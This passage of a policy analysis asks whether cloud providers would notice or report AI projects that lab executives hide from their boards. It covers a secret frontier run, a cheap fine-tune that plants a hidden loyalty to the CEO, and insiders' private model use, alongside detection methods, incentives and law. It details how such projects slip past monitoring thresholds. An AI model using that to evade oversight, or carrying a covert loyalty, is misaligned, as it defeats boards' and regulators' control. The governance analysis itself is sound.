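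The first three premises therefore hold, but the fourth fails. The lab could truthfully tell the provider that it was training its next model, and the provider has no list of what the directors have approved. A $144 million order is only about 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so nobody at the provider would find it strange if the directors had never looked at it separately.

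The secret could still come out by accident, for instance if an executive at the provider congratulated one of the lab's directors on the new cluster. This is more likely here than in the other examples because a new order involves senior people from both companies.

### The same run on reserved chips

The lab might already have enough chips. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, and 50,000 chips would be about 23% of the chips there. In the contracts that Willison quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, after an initial period at a lower rate, for capacity at both Colossus sites. Two months would cost $2.5 billion with or without the secret run, so the sales and finance staff would see nothing new, as with the smaller project in a reserved block.

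Competent operations engineers would very likely notice this. At eight chips per server, 6,250 servers would stop running other jobs and start working as one group, and some would almost certainly break down over the 60 days.

But frontier labs routinely start large runs. Anthropic had two new models in September 2026, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. The provider's engineers would assume that this run was for the next model. The claim fails at the fourth premise again, and this time the people who know about the run are less likely to meet one of the lab's directors.

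The lab's own staff have a better chance of noticing. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that average rate, the lab would lose almost $1 billion in sales if it took all 50,000 chips from serving customers. If it took them from research instead, the researchers would want to know where they had gone.

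### A retraining that creates a hidden loyalty

In the third example, a few engineers retrain a finished model so that it secretly favours the chief executive. They use 64 H100s for a day:

64 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 operations.

That is about 1/47,000 of the frontier run's computation, and 0.3% of what a 20,000-chip cluster can do in a day. Small retraining jobs can still change a model's behaviour a lot. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published.

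For this job, the provider would have records of eight servers busy for a day, a small group of chips exchanging data, and some reading and writing of storage. On a managed cluster, it would also have a job name and a user.

A classifier like the one Rahman and Tajdari built might well recognise the job as training. Their data included 42 runs of LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. But if the lab used a tenth of a 20,000-chip cluster for one-day experiments of this size, it would run about 31 at once and more than 900 in a month. The provider would have no reason to investigate one of these small jobs if it finished normally.

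A server failure could draw attention to the job, but the job probably wouldn't have one. It uses eight servers for one day, or 8 server-days, while the frontier run takes 375,000 server-days. If every server is equally likely to fail on any given day, the frontier run would have about 47,000 times as many failures.

The claim fails in practice at the third premise, because nobody would interpret the records, though someone probably could. An engineer who did look would get stuck at the fourth premise, because the loyalty is in the training examples and the job would look much like any other fine-tuning job.

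### Private use of a finished model

In the fourth project, a few insiders use 1,000 chips for 90 days to run a finished model that works only for them, with no further training. They might have the model do research, write software or plan how to keep control of the company.

At 10% of their theoretical maximum speed, 1,000 chips could run about 10,000 copies of a model with 100 billion weights, each producing 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Such a model needs about 200 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 500,000 tokens a second in total. By comparison, the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents.

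The provider would correctly conclude that the chips were answering queries. A network engineer might notice that they exchanged little data with the internet, since no customers were using them. But the same is true of much of a lab's legitimate internal use, which is extensive. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026.

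Internal use is also hard to find in the accounts because they combine it with training and research. The insiders' $4.3 million would be less than 0.1% of the $5.93 billion or more that Tom's Hardware estimates for all three in the first half of 2026.

The claim fails at the third premise for a different reason than in the retraining example. Even a provider that studied these chips closely could not tell the insiders' questions from other employees' questions. The lab's own logs normally record who sent each request, so its security staff are much better placed to notice the insiders' use.

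### A run in a data centre that the lab owns

If the lab trained the frontier model in its own building with its own staff, the claim would fail at the first premise, since there would be no provider. A chip company would have a record of selling the lab 50,000 chips, and a utility would have a record of the electricity it supplied, but neither would be hosting the run. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a company operating its own hardware controls all the software on it, so an outside monitor would need chips that resist tampering.

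Google, Meta and SpaceXAI already train this way, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem able to at this scale yet.

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the whole $482 million would have bought about 16,000 chips and left no money for a building to house them. That many chips is less than a third of what the frontier run needs, but 250 times what the small retraining needs.

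Under its Anthropic Direct strategy, the company commits to buildings early and leases the chips for them later. The first of these facilities began operating in 2026, and the company's prospectus lists Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. Anthropic (2025) had announced custom-built sites with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, due to open in 2026.

In August 2026 Anthropic and two investors set up Theseus Infrastructure, another source of data centres. Macquarie (2026) describes it as a platform to "develop, operate and lease" data centres to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Funds managed by Macquarie and the Singaporean investor GIC will own the platform. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, says that Anthropic will neither own nor fund the sites.

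These arrangements leave an outside company in the building, but if Anthropic leases the chips itself and runs all the software on them, that company might know little more than a landlord does. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired power stations, with Anthropic paying for the fuel. The station's operators would know how much electricity the campus was using at any moment, but not which job was using it.

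OpenAI is closer to having its own campus but will have to wait longer to use it. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* says the company is designing and developing Project Camellia, a Georgia site with 3.2 gigawatts of power arriving in phases between 2028 and 2032. Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* calls it OpenAI's first self-built campus in Georgia, where the company already buys capacity from others. County commissioners approved the site plan in November 2026, but Effingham Herald's *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* reports that the project needs more approvals before construction can begin.

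Once Camellia has all its power, the frontier run would use about 2% of it, which the utility couldn't pick out of the total. Spiess reports in *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center Development Near Savannah, Georgia* that an independent firm will publish an annual audit of the project. But the audit will check OpenAI's commitments to the community, such as those on electricity costs, so the auditors would have no obvious reason to ask what OpenAI was training.

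### When a lab has several providers

Mint names eight companies that have large contracts with Anthropic, though some supply chips or equipment rather than hosting. Anthropic's own software assigns jobs to the providers, so only Anthropic can count all the jobs, while Amazon can count those on its own machines.

Dividing work among providers matters less for one enormous run, which usually stays on one site, where a single host can see nearly all of it. But one provider might host a model's long first run, another its later training, and a third the finished model. The first would see a huge job without learning what became of the model, and the third wouldn't know how the lab had trained the model it was hosting. A lab might well divide its work this way simply because of where it has chips available.

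Using more providers also means that more people might notice something odd. Suppose a single host has a 10% chance of noticing. If four hosts each had the same chance independently, at least one would notice 34% of the time. But each host would see only part of the project, and if that cut each one's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one noticed would be about 8%.

These percentages are invented, and it isn't clear which case is closer to the truth. Dividing the work among more hosts should make discovery more likely if hosts find things out mainly through chance conversations, but less likely if they do so by seeing how the pieces fit together.

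### Adding up jobs across providers

Seferis and Fist propose a way for providers to put the pieces back together. They want to catch developers who divide a training run among several jobs, accounts or providers so that each part stays below a legal reporting threshold. They call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting up bank transactions to avoid reports to the authorities. Their method rests on five assumptions:

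1. Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
2. Providers can record the type and number of chips in each job, how long it runs, how much data it exchanges and how much energy it uses. Some also record how busy the chips are.
3. Providers know who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a regulator.
5. The developer wants to finish within about 18 months. Forcing it to take three years or more would count as success, because the frontier would have moved on by then.

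The second and third assumptions are mostly realistic, at least for providers that rent out the machines. The first looks weaker than it did. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have signed or reportedly signed contracts with about a dozen companies, though some of these couldn't host a frontier run. Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important, and they acknowledge that the fourth assumption is only partly in place.

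The method has two stages. In the first, the software labels each job. If the customer says the job is training, the software labels it as training. Otherwise it compares the job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between servers. It labels the job as training if it reaches all three, possible training if it reaches only some, and something else if it reaches none. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations for the first threshold, a hundredth of the old US reporting level, because several smaller jobs could add up to a large run.

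The software then adds together the customer's possible training jobs, including those that run one after another and those that run at the same time and exchange enough data. It flags the customer for inspection if the combined operations reach the legal threshold, or if the combined speed could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. A run of 10^26 operations over three years needs about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at their rated peak speed.

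Seferis and Fist argue for the method but don't test it on any records. They point out that a developer can disguise a job only by adding activity to it, since the training still needs the same computation. Splitting a run into consecutive pieces doesn't hide it, because the software adds them up. Pieces that run at the same time normally have to exchange huge amounts of data.

Researchers have found ways to reduce that exchange about 500-fold, but the experiments cited used only four servers with eight GPUs each. Seferis and Fist expect the remaining traffic from a frontier run to be noticeable but concede that their method would fail if the pieces could train almost independently. Rahman and Tajdari add that the method depends on each host classifying its own jobs reliably.

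Both rented frontier runs would easily exceed the thresholds. The software would probably label the private use as possible training, because it counts the operations the chips could have done at full speed, about 7.8 × 10^24. This would be a mistake, but Seferis and Fist would rather inspect too many jobs than too few. The 64-chip retraining is far below the thresholds for operations and speed, so if it is labelled at all, it would be because of its fast links. Seferis and Fist recognise retraining that takes little compute as a gap, though they discuss it only for models with public weights.

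A bigger problem is that the second stage flags the customer rather than a particular job. OpenAI and Anthropic openly train frontier models, so they would presumably be flagged all the time. The method could catch a company that trained more than it told a regulator. To expose a project hidden from the lab's board, an inspector would also need to get a list of the runs the board knew about and subtract them from the total.

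To calculate the total, providers would have to share information about their customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would each have to report Anthropic's largest jobs. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with codes, but so few labs use 50,000 chips at once that a competitor could probably guess which lab a code stood for. According to Forlini, Anthropic already warns investors that its cloud providers may "gain insight" into its computing needs and use it to compete, and it would be unlikely to want them to pool what they know.

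A regulator could avoid most of this problem by collecting the reports without passing them on. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, since the US, the EU and China would have to agree on an international body and a common procedure. They suggest that providers might exchange the information voluntarily in the meantime. That seems optimistic, because the providers compete with one another and with the customer.

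### The projects and the premises

The table assumes that nobody inside the lab has told the provider about the project. "Fails" marks the first premise that doesn't hold.

| Project | 1. Runs on a provider's machines | 2. Leaves traces there | 3. Someone can interpret them | 4. Someone can tell it is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run on newly ordered chips | Yes | Order, invoice, power, traffic and faults | Yes, perhaps from the order alone | Fails: it looks like the lab's next model |
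| The same run on reserved chips | Yes | Power, traffic and faults, but no new order | Yes, by the provider's engineers | Fails: it looks like the lab's next model |
| Retraining that creates a hidden loyalty | Yes | Eight servers busy for a day | Fails in practice: nobody has a reason to look | No: the loyalty is in the training examples |
| Private use of a finished model | Yes | Chips answering queries | Fails: it looks like other internal use | No: the lab has the logs of who sent each request |
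| Frontier run in the lab's own data centre | Fails: there is no provider | Only with the utility and suppliers | No: they see totals and purchases | No |

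## Whether a provider that knew would speak or act

Suppose somebody sends a cloud provider a precise tip about Harbour, the 5,000-chip project, and a senior executive at the provider confirms it from the usage records. The provider now knows that the project exists and that the lab's executives are hiding it from the other directors. Whether it speaks or acts depends on the fifth premise, that someone at the provider has a reason to speak and a person to tell who isn't in on the secret.

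The provider could keep quiet, ask the lab's executives, write to one of the lab's directors, report the matter to a government or cut off the lab's access to the machines. Asking the executives is the most natural choice because account managers talk to them all the time. But it would only warn the people hiding the project, so a letter to an independent director would be far more useful.

### What the provider could lose

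Some providers have promised their shareholders a lot of revenue that depends on one lab. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog came from OpenAI. The backlog is revenue that customers have contracted for but Microsoft hasn't yet earned. Oracle reported a backlog of $523 billion at the end of November 2025. If that included all of OpenAI's $300 billion contract, OpenAI accounted for 57% of it. Both figures are about a year old, so the shares may have changed.

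Anthropic's share at Amazon and Google is harder to calculate because, as Cape Fear Advisors point out, its two largest cloud deals never appear as separate lines in the suppliers' accounts.

SpaceX's dependence is clearer. Anthropic supplied about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Anthropic and Google together provide more than half of the company's revenue.

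A provider that earns a lot from a lab can still have some protection if it speaks out. Anthropic's long contract with Amazon commits it to pay at least $110 billion, even if Amazon angers it. SpaceX has less protection because Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic also relies on its cloud providers to sell Claude. According to Reuters, 47% of its 2025 sales, or about $2.16 billion, went through Amazon and Google. At the end of that year, such partners were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million customers owed Anthropic. A lab in this position would find it hard to punish both companies, although it could place its next big order with another provider.

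Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its reliance on a few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest". Its concern is that such a conflict could lead a provider to harm the lab, for instance by giving it less computing power. If a lab were running a secret project, the conflict could instead lead a provider to protect the lab's executives.

### Shares that rise with the lab

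Amazon has a roughly 9% economic stake in Anthropic, according to Bloomberg calculations in Hindustan Times. Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at about 14% in June. At the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking in September, those stakes would be worth about $180 billion and $280 billion, before any dilution from new shares. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI was worth $135 billion in October 2025, according to Mint.

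If news of a secret project cut Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $18 billion on paper. That is more than Anthropic's minimum payments, which average about $11 billion a year.

However, keeping quiet is risky too. Suppose that a later scandal, in which it emerged that Amazon had known all along, would cost Amazon three times as much, or $54 billion. If Amazon cared only about money, it would go public only if it thought the secret had more than a one-in-three chance of coming out anyway:

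18 ÷ 54 = 1/3.

These losses are invented, but comparing them shows why a large shareholder might prefer to warn the board privately. If Amazon wrote to a director and the board quietly stopped Harbour, the share price might not move. An investor therefore has a decent financial reason to tell the board and a strong one not to tell anyone else.

Investors can also put pressure on a lab privately. Google made $30 billion of the investment it promised in April conditional on milestones, according to Fortune. But Rijo reports that the contracts let Google tie this sum to revenue targets, so a secret project that didn't affect revenue wouldn't by itself give Google a reason to withhold the money.

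### Confidentiality and whom to tell

Contracts between labs and providers normally require each company to keep the other's information confidential. A provider that told a newspaper about Harbour would probably breach that duty. Telling a government is safer if the law requires the disclosure, since commercial contracts usually make an exception for that.

Confidentiality is a weaker obstacle to writing to the lab's directors than it first appears, because the provider owes that duty to the lab, and the directors are part of the lab. If Amazon wrote to an Anthropic director, it wouldn't obviously be giving Anthropic's secrets to an outsider. However, the contract might name the people who may receive account information, and a cautious lawyer at the provider might insist on writing only to them.

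A provider's employee would find it easier still to speak up if the director asked first. Answering a customer's question about its own usage is an ordinary part of the job and carries less personal risk than volunteering a suspicion about the customer's chief executive.

A provider's engineer who didn't know any of Anthropic's directors might approach an outside evaluator. Six employees of METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, now have access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems, according to IBTimes UK. They are supposed to be independent of the lab's executives and would understand the significance of a hidden training run. But Anthropic can redact specified confidential information, so they might not be able to check everything the engineer told them.

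### Leaders who approve

The provider's leaders might also think the project is a good idea. They might believe that the lab needs secrecy to stay ahead of China, or that its directors are too timid. The lab's chief executive could have told them about the project privately.

Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 is a partial precedent. The board removed him as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days Microsoft had offered him a job and said his colleagues could join him. He soon returned to OpenAI, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

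When Altman and OpenAI's board were in dispute over whether he had been honest with them, Microsoft, the lab's main cloud provider, backed Altman. Microsoft had a lot of money at stake and little warning, and nobody has shown that Altman was hiding a training run. Still, a director who hoped for a confidential call from Microsoft would have to take that support for Altman into account.

Amazon's and Google's formal rights don't help them much either. Their shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so they can't use them to replace a director who ignores them, and their leaders may decide it is wiser to stay friendly with Anthropic's executives.

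### Reasons to speak

A provider that competes with a lab might want to expose it. Microsoft added OpenAI to the list of competitors in its annual report in 2024, according to Mint, and Google and SpaceX train their own frontier models. Anthropic has warned that its providers could favour their own products in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

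The investments and rent weaken this motive. Udinmwen reports that Musk has warned staff that renting out SpaceX's computing could be more profitable than developing new AI with it. A company that takes this view would gain little from a scandal that shuts down its tenant. Even a pure rival might prefer to keep the secret and raise it in the next price negotiation.

Fear of liability is a more reliable motive because it can outweigh friendship between executives. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, an outsider who knowingly takes part in a breach of duty by a company's officers can be liable to that company. It is uncertain whether renting out chips on the usual terms counts as taking part. US law generally doesn't require a company to report a customer's wrongdoing just because it knows about it. The provider's lawyers would probably advise it to ask questions, write down the answers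 and avoid giving the project any special help.

Democrats plan to pursue corporate liability legislation for AI when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed by IBTimes UK. Such a law could make providers more willing to speak, but if liability depended on what a provider actually knew, it would also give providers a reason to avoid finding out.

Concern for its reputation can lead a provider to act. Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit after press reports about how the unit used them. But that pressure came from publicity, which a secret project doesn't face while it stays secret. Microsoft could also point to a breach of its terms of service. Providers' use policies typically forbid crime, fraud, attacks on other systems and similar abuses, but they don't normally require a customer to keep its board informed. A provider that wanted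 to act against Harbour might therefore struggle to find a rule that Harbour had broken.

### Switching off the machines

In their comment on export controls, Heim and Egan write that a cloud provider can restrict or shut off access "at any stage", whereas a chip seller has no control over the chips after the sale.

Stopping a training run is technically easy for a provider, which can block the lab's accounts, disconnect its servers from the network or cut their power. AWS's standard customer agreement also lets AWS suspend service immediately on notice for several reasons, including a security risk or use that could expose it to liability. Big labs negotiate their own contracts, so Anthropic may have much better protection against suspension.

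If Amazon wrongly suspended Anthropic's machines, that could be a material breach, which would allow Anthropic to leave its Amazon contract. Amazon would then have risked up to $110 billion to stop a $7.2 million project. Even a justified suspension would lose Amazon money because, as Sean notes, Anthropic pays the contract minimums only as the providers deliver the capacity.

A provider would also find it difficult to stop only the secret project. If it disconnected Harbour's 625 servers, the people running the project could restart from the last checkpoint on other machines in the lab's pool. Disconnecting all the lab's machines would stop Claude for paying customers, including some who buy it from that same provider, and interrupt the lab's safety research.

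The threat still matters. OpenAI warned investors that it could suffer if Microsoft "modifies or terminates" their commercial partnership, according to a document that CNBC obtained and Mint quoted. OpenAI called this a standard disclosure that it had used for years. But a threat is most useful when the provider can tell the lab how to avoid it. A provider could demand to see the board's approval for every large run, but no contract is known to give it that right.

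### Musk's condition

One provider's chief executive has publicly threatened to take computing away from labs over what their AI does. In May 2026, after SpaceX agreed to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Musk wrote on X that his company would supply AI developers that were "taking the right steps" to make AI good for humanity, but reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison).

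The posts are genuine, but their legal force is doubtful. Fortune (2026) calls this a "kill-switch clause" and says it wasn't in the press release. According to Euronews (2026), nobody has confirmed whether it is in the contract.

SpaceX can end its lease with Anthropic without such a clause. In CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*, Musk describes a 180-day lease, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point" if computing became scarce. He promised Anthropic a reasonable transition out of the lease.

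Harbour takes 30 days and the 50,000-chip frontier runs take 60, so they would finish before the 90-day notice expired. SpaceX would also give up a lot of money. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times, Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which comes to about $37 billion a year.

Musk's condition is also about harm rather than secrecy. He might judge as harmful a model with a hidden loyalty to Anthropic's chief executive, or an ordinary model. Willison presumes that Musk would decide this himself and calls it a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

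The notice clause could serve commercial ends too. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports investor Chamath Palihapitiya's argument that SpaceX could end the lease during a shortage and offer a new one at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if computing became cheap. His point is fair, but a lab short of computing would still struggle to tell a threat to end the lease on principle from a negotiating tactic.

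### What the law has asked of providers

No US law described here requires a provider to tell anyone that an American lab is hiding a project. The closest attempts to create such a requirement have lapsed, stalled or failed.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered large clusters as well as foreign customers' training runs. It required the government to make companies report the location and computing power of any cluster they owned that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s calculating with 16-bit numbers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

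In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order's requirements for providers. They would have had to check whether each customer was foreign and verify the identity of those who were. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order. It could still finalize the identity checks, because they also rest on an order Trump signed at the end of his first term, but it is unclear whether it intends to. The checks would make little difference here, because providers already know who Anthropic and OpenAI are.

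California came closer with SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety that its legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have made the operator of a large cluster do the following when a customer used enough computing to train a model that the bill covered:

- Find out who the customer was and the business purpose of its use.
- Assess whether the customer intended to train such a model.
- Keep records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request.
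- Be able to shut down promptly all the resources that the customer was using to train or run its models.

Under the bill, a new model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The frontier runs in the earlier examples, at 1.04 × 10^26 operations and $144 million, would only just qualify. Harbour and the 64-chip retraining alter existing models and would be far below the bill's separate threshold for altered models.

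Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest models, when he argued that smaller ones could be just as dangerous. His criticism applies to the 64-chip retraining. But even for a frontier run, the lab could have given "research and development" as its business purpose, and the provider would have sent its records to the Attorney General only if asked.

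### An engineer who wants to report it

If the provider's leaders decide to keep quiet, an employee might still speak. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger from the developer's activities or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

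The act protects employees of the developer whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it generally does not protect a provider's employees who report a lab. An Amazon network engineer who learned about Harbour, for example, would not be covered. A provider that trains frontier models would have to protect its own safety staff, but only when they reported on the provider's own activities. The act places no duties on a provider as the host of somebody else's model.

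California's general whistleblower statute could also protect the engineer. It covers employees who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, and courts have applied it to breaches by people other than the employer. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to tell the state about catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If Harbour broke those rules, a Californian engineer at the provider could report the breach under the general statute.

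Federal law also gives individuals immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties. The informant doesn't have to work for the company being reported, so a cloud provider's employee might qualify by reporting that a lab had misled its investors about a project.

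As written, Europe's rules fit the situation better. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act, including those who work for a company's suppliers. These protections would be more useful to an engineer in the EU than to one in the United States.

All of these protections apply only to someone who suspects a breach of some law. It may not be illegal for a chief executive to keep a training run secret from the other directors, particularly if the run is small and nothing has gone wrong yet. An engineer would have only a few logs from which to judge whether a law had been broken, and might sensibly decide to say nothing.

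### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues would replace this guesswork with legal duties. They propose that providers take on four roles in the regulation of frontier AI:

| Role | What the provider does | What it could add in Harbour's case |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, code and data from theft and attack | Little, and strong security may hide the project better |
| Record keeper | Collects and keeps basic information on customers and their use of chips | Evidence of dates and scale for an investigator |
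| Verifier | Checks who customers are, and whether their work matches what they have reported | A contradiction, if the lab had to report the run and didn't |
| Enforcer | Restricts a customer that breaks the rules, or reports it to a regulator | A way to stop the run, once someone has shown a breach |

They argue that other industries already work like this. Airlines have to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people, and banks have to verify their customers and block illegal payments. Cloud providers themselves have legal duties to find and report images of child abuse. Frontier labs should be easier to supervise than bank customers because there are very few of them and only a few companies can host them.

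The proposal addresses both parts of the fifth premise. Providers would have a reason to speak, because the law would require it, and a regulator to tell. An executive who reported a customer could explain that the law required it, which might limit the damage to the relationship.

Heim and colleagues think that in many cases providers should keep their records to themselves and hand them over only in response to something like a warrant. This would help with a secret project only if the regulator already suspected it. Heim and colleagues also suggest that regulators might require automatic reports of large training runs. These would be much more useful, because a regulator could compare them with the lab's own reports and ask the directors about any run the lab had not reported.

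Harbour would probably escape even then, because it is too small for a threshold aimed at frontier training. A law could set the threshold lower, but labs run so many small jobs that most of the reports the regulator received would be irrelevant. The rules would also have to make hiding a run from the board a breach. Heim and colleagues mention verifying that AI development follows company policies as well as regulations, so a lab's own rule about board approval might count.

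### Privacy, migration and power

People are likely to object first that providers would be spying on their customers. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme would cover a handful of large companies and would mostly use information that providers already collect without reading code or data. They add that privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals much more than companies. Heim and Egan go further, saying that controls of this kind don't require any loss of privacy.

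That claim is too strong, because usage records can still reveal a lab's commercial secrets. Heim and Egan offer a partial remedy, in which information passes only from the industry to the government. They also suggest a cryptographic method that would let a provider learn only when one of its big customers was using a lot of computing elsewhere. Heim and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the reports and that lawmakers would have to weigh that risk against the benefits.

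Customers might also move to countries with looser rules. Both papers say the rules should eventually be international. Heim and Egan think the US could act alone for a while because American companies dominate the cloud market, as long as it set the threshold high enough not to affect most customers. The 2026 contracts strengthen this argument, since Anthropic can't easily get out of its minimum payments to three American companies.

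A lab could more easily move the training run to its own data centers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that host their own training runs, which would close the legal loophole. But the executives hiding the project would be in charge of the people who had to report it.

The hardest objection is that the scheme would give Amazon, Google and Microsoft a legal role in deciding whether the labs could keep training, when they already invest in the labs, sell their models and compete with them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the competition concerns and leave a detailed discussion to others, but they expect the effect to be limited because the rules would apply only to providers with very large clusters and to customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

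That reply doesn't really answer the objection, because the few companies the rules would cover are the same ones whose power over the labs worries regulators. Google could slow Claude's development while Gemini caught up, and say it was only checking for a violation.

The design has a better safeguard, since the provider would take actions that the rules had defined in advance. If a regulator also had to confirm a violation before the provider cut anyone off, Google would have much less room to invent a violation. But a 30-day run might be over before the confirmation arrived.
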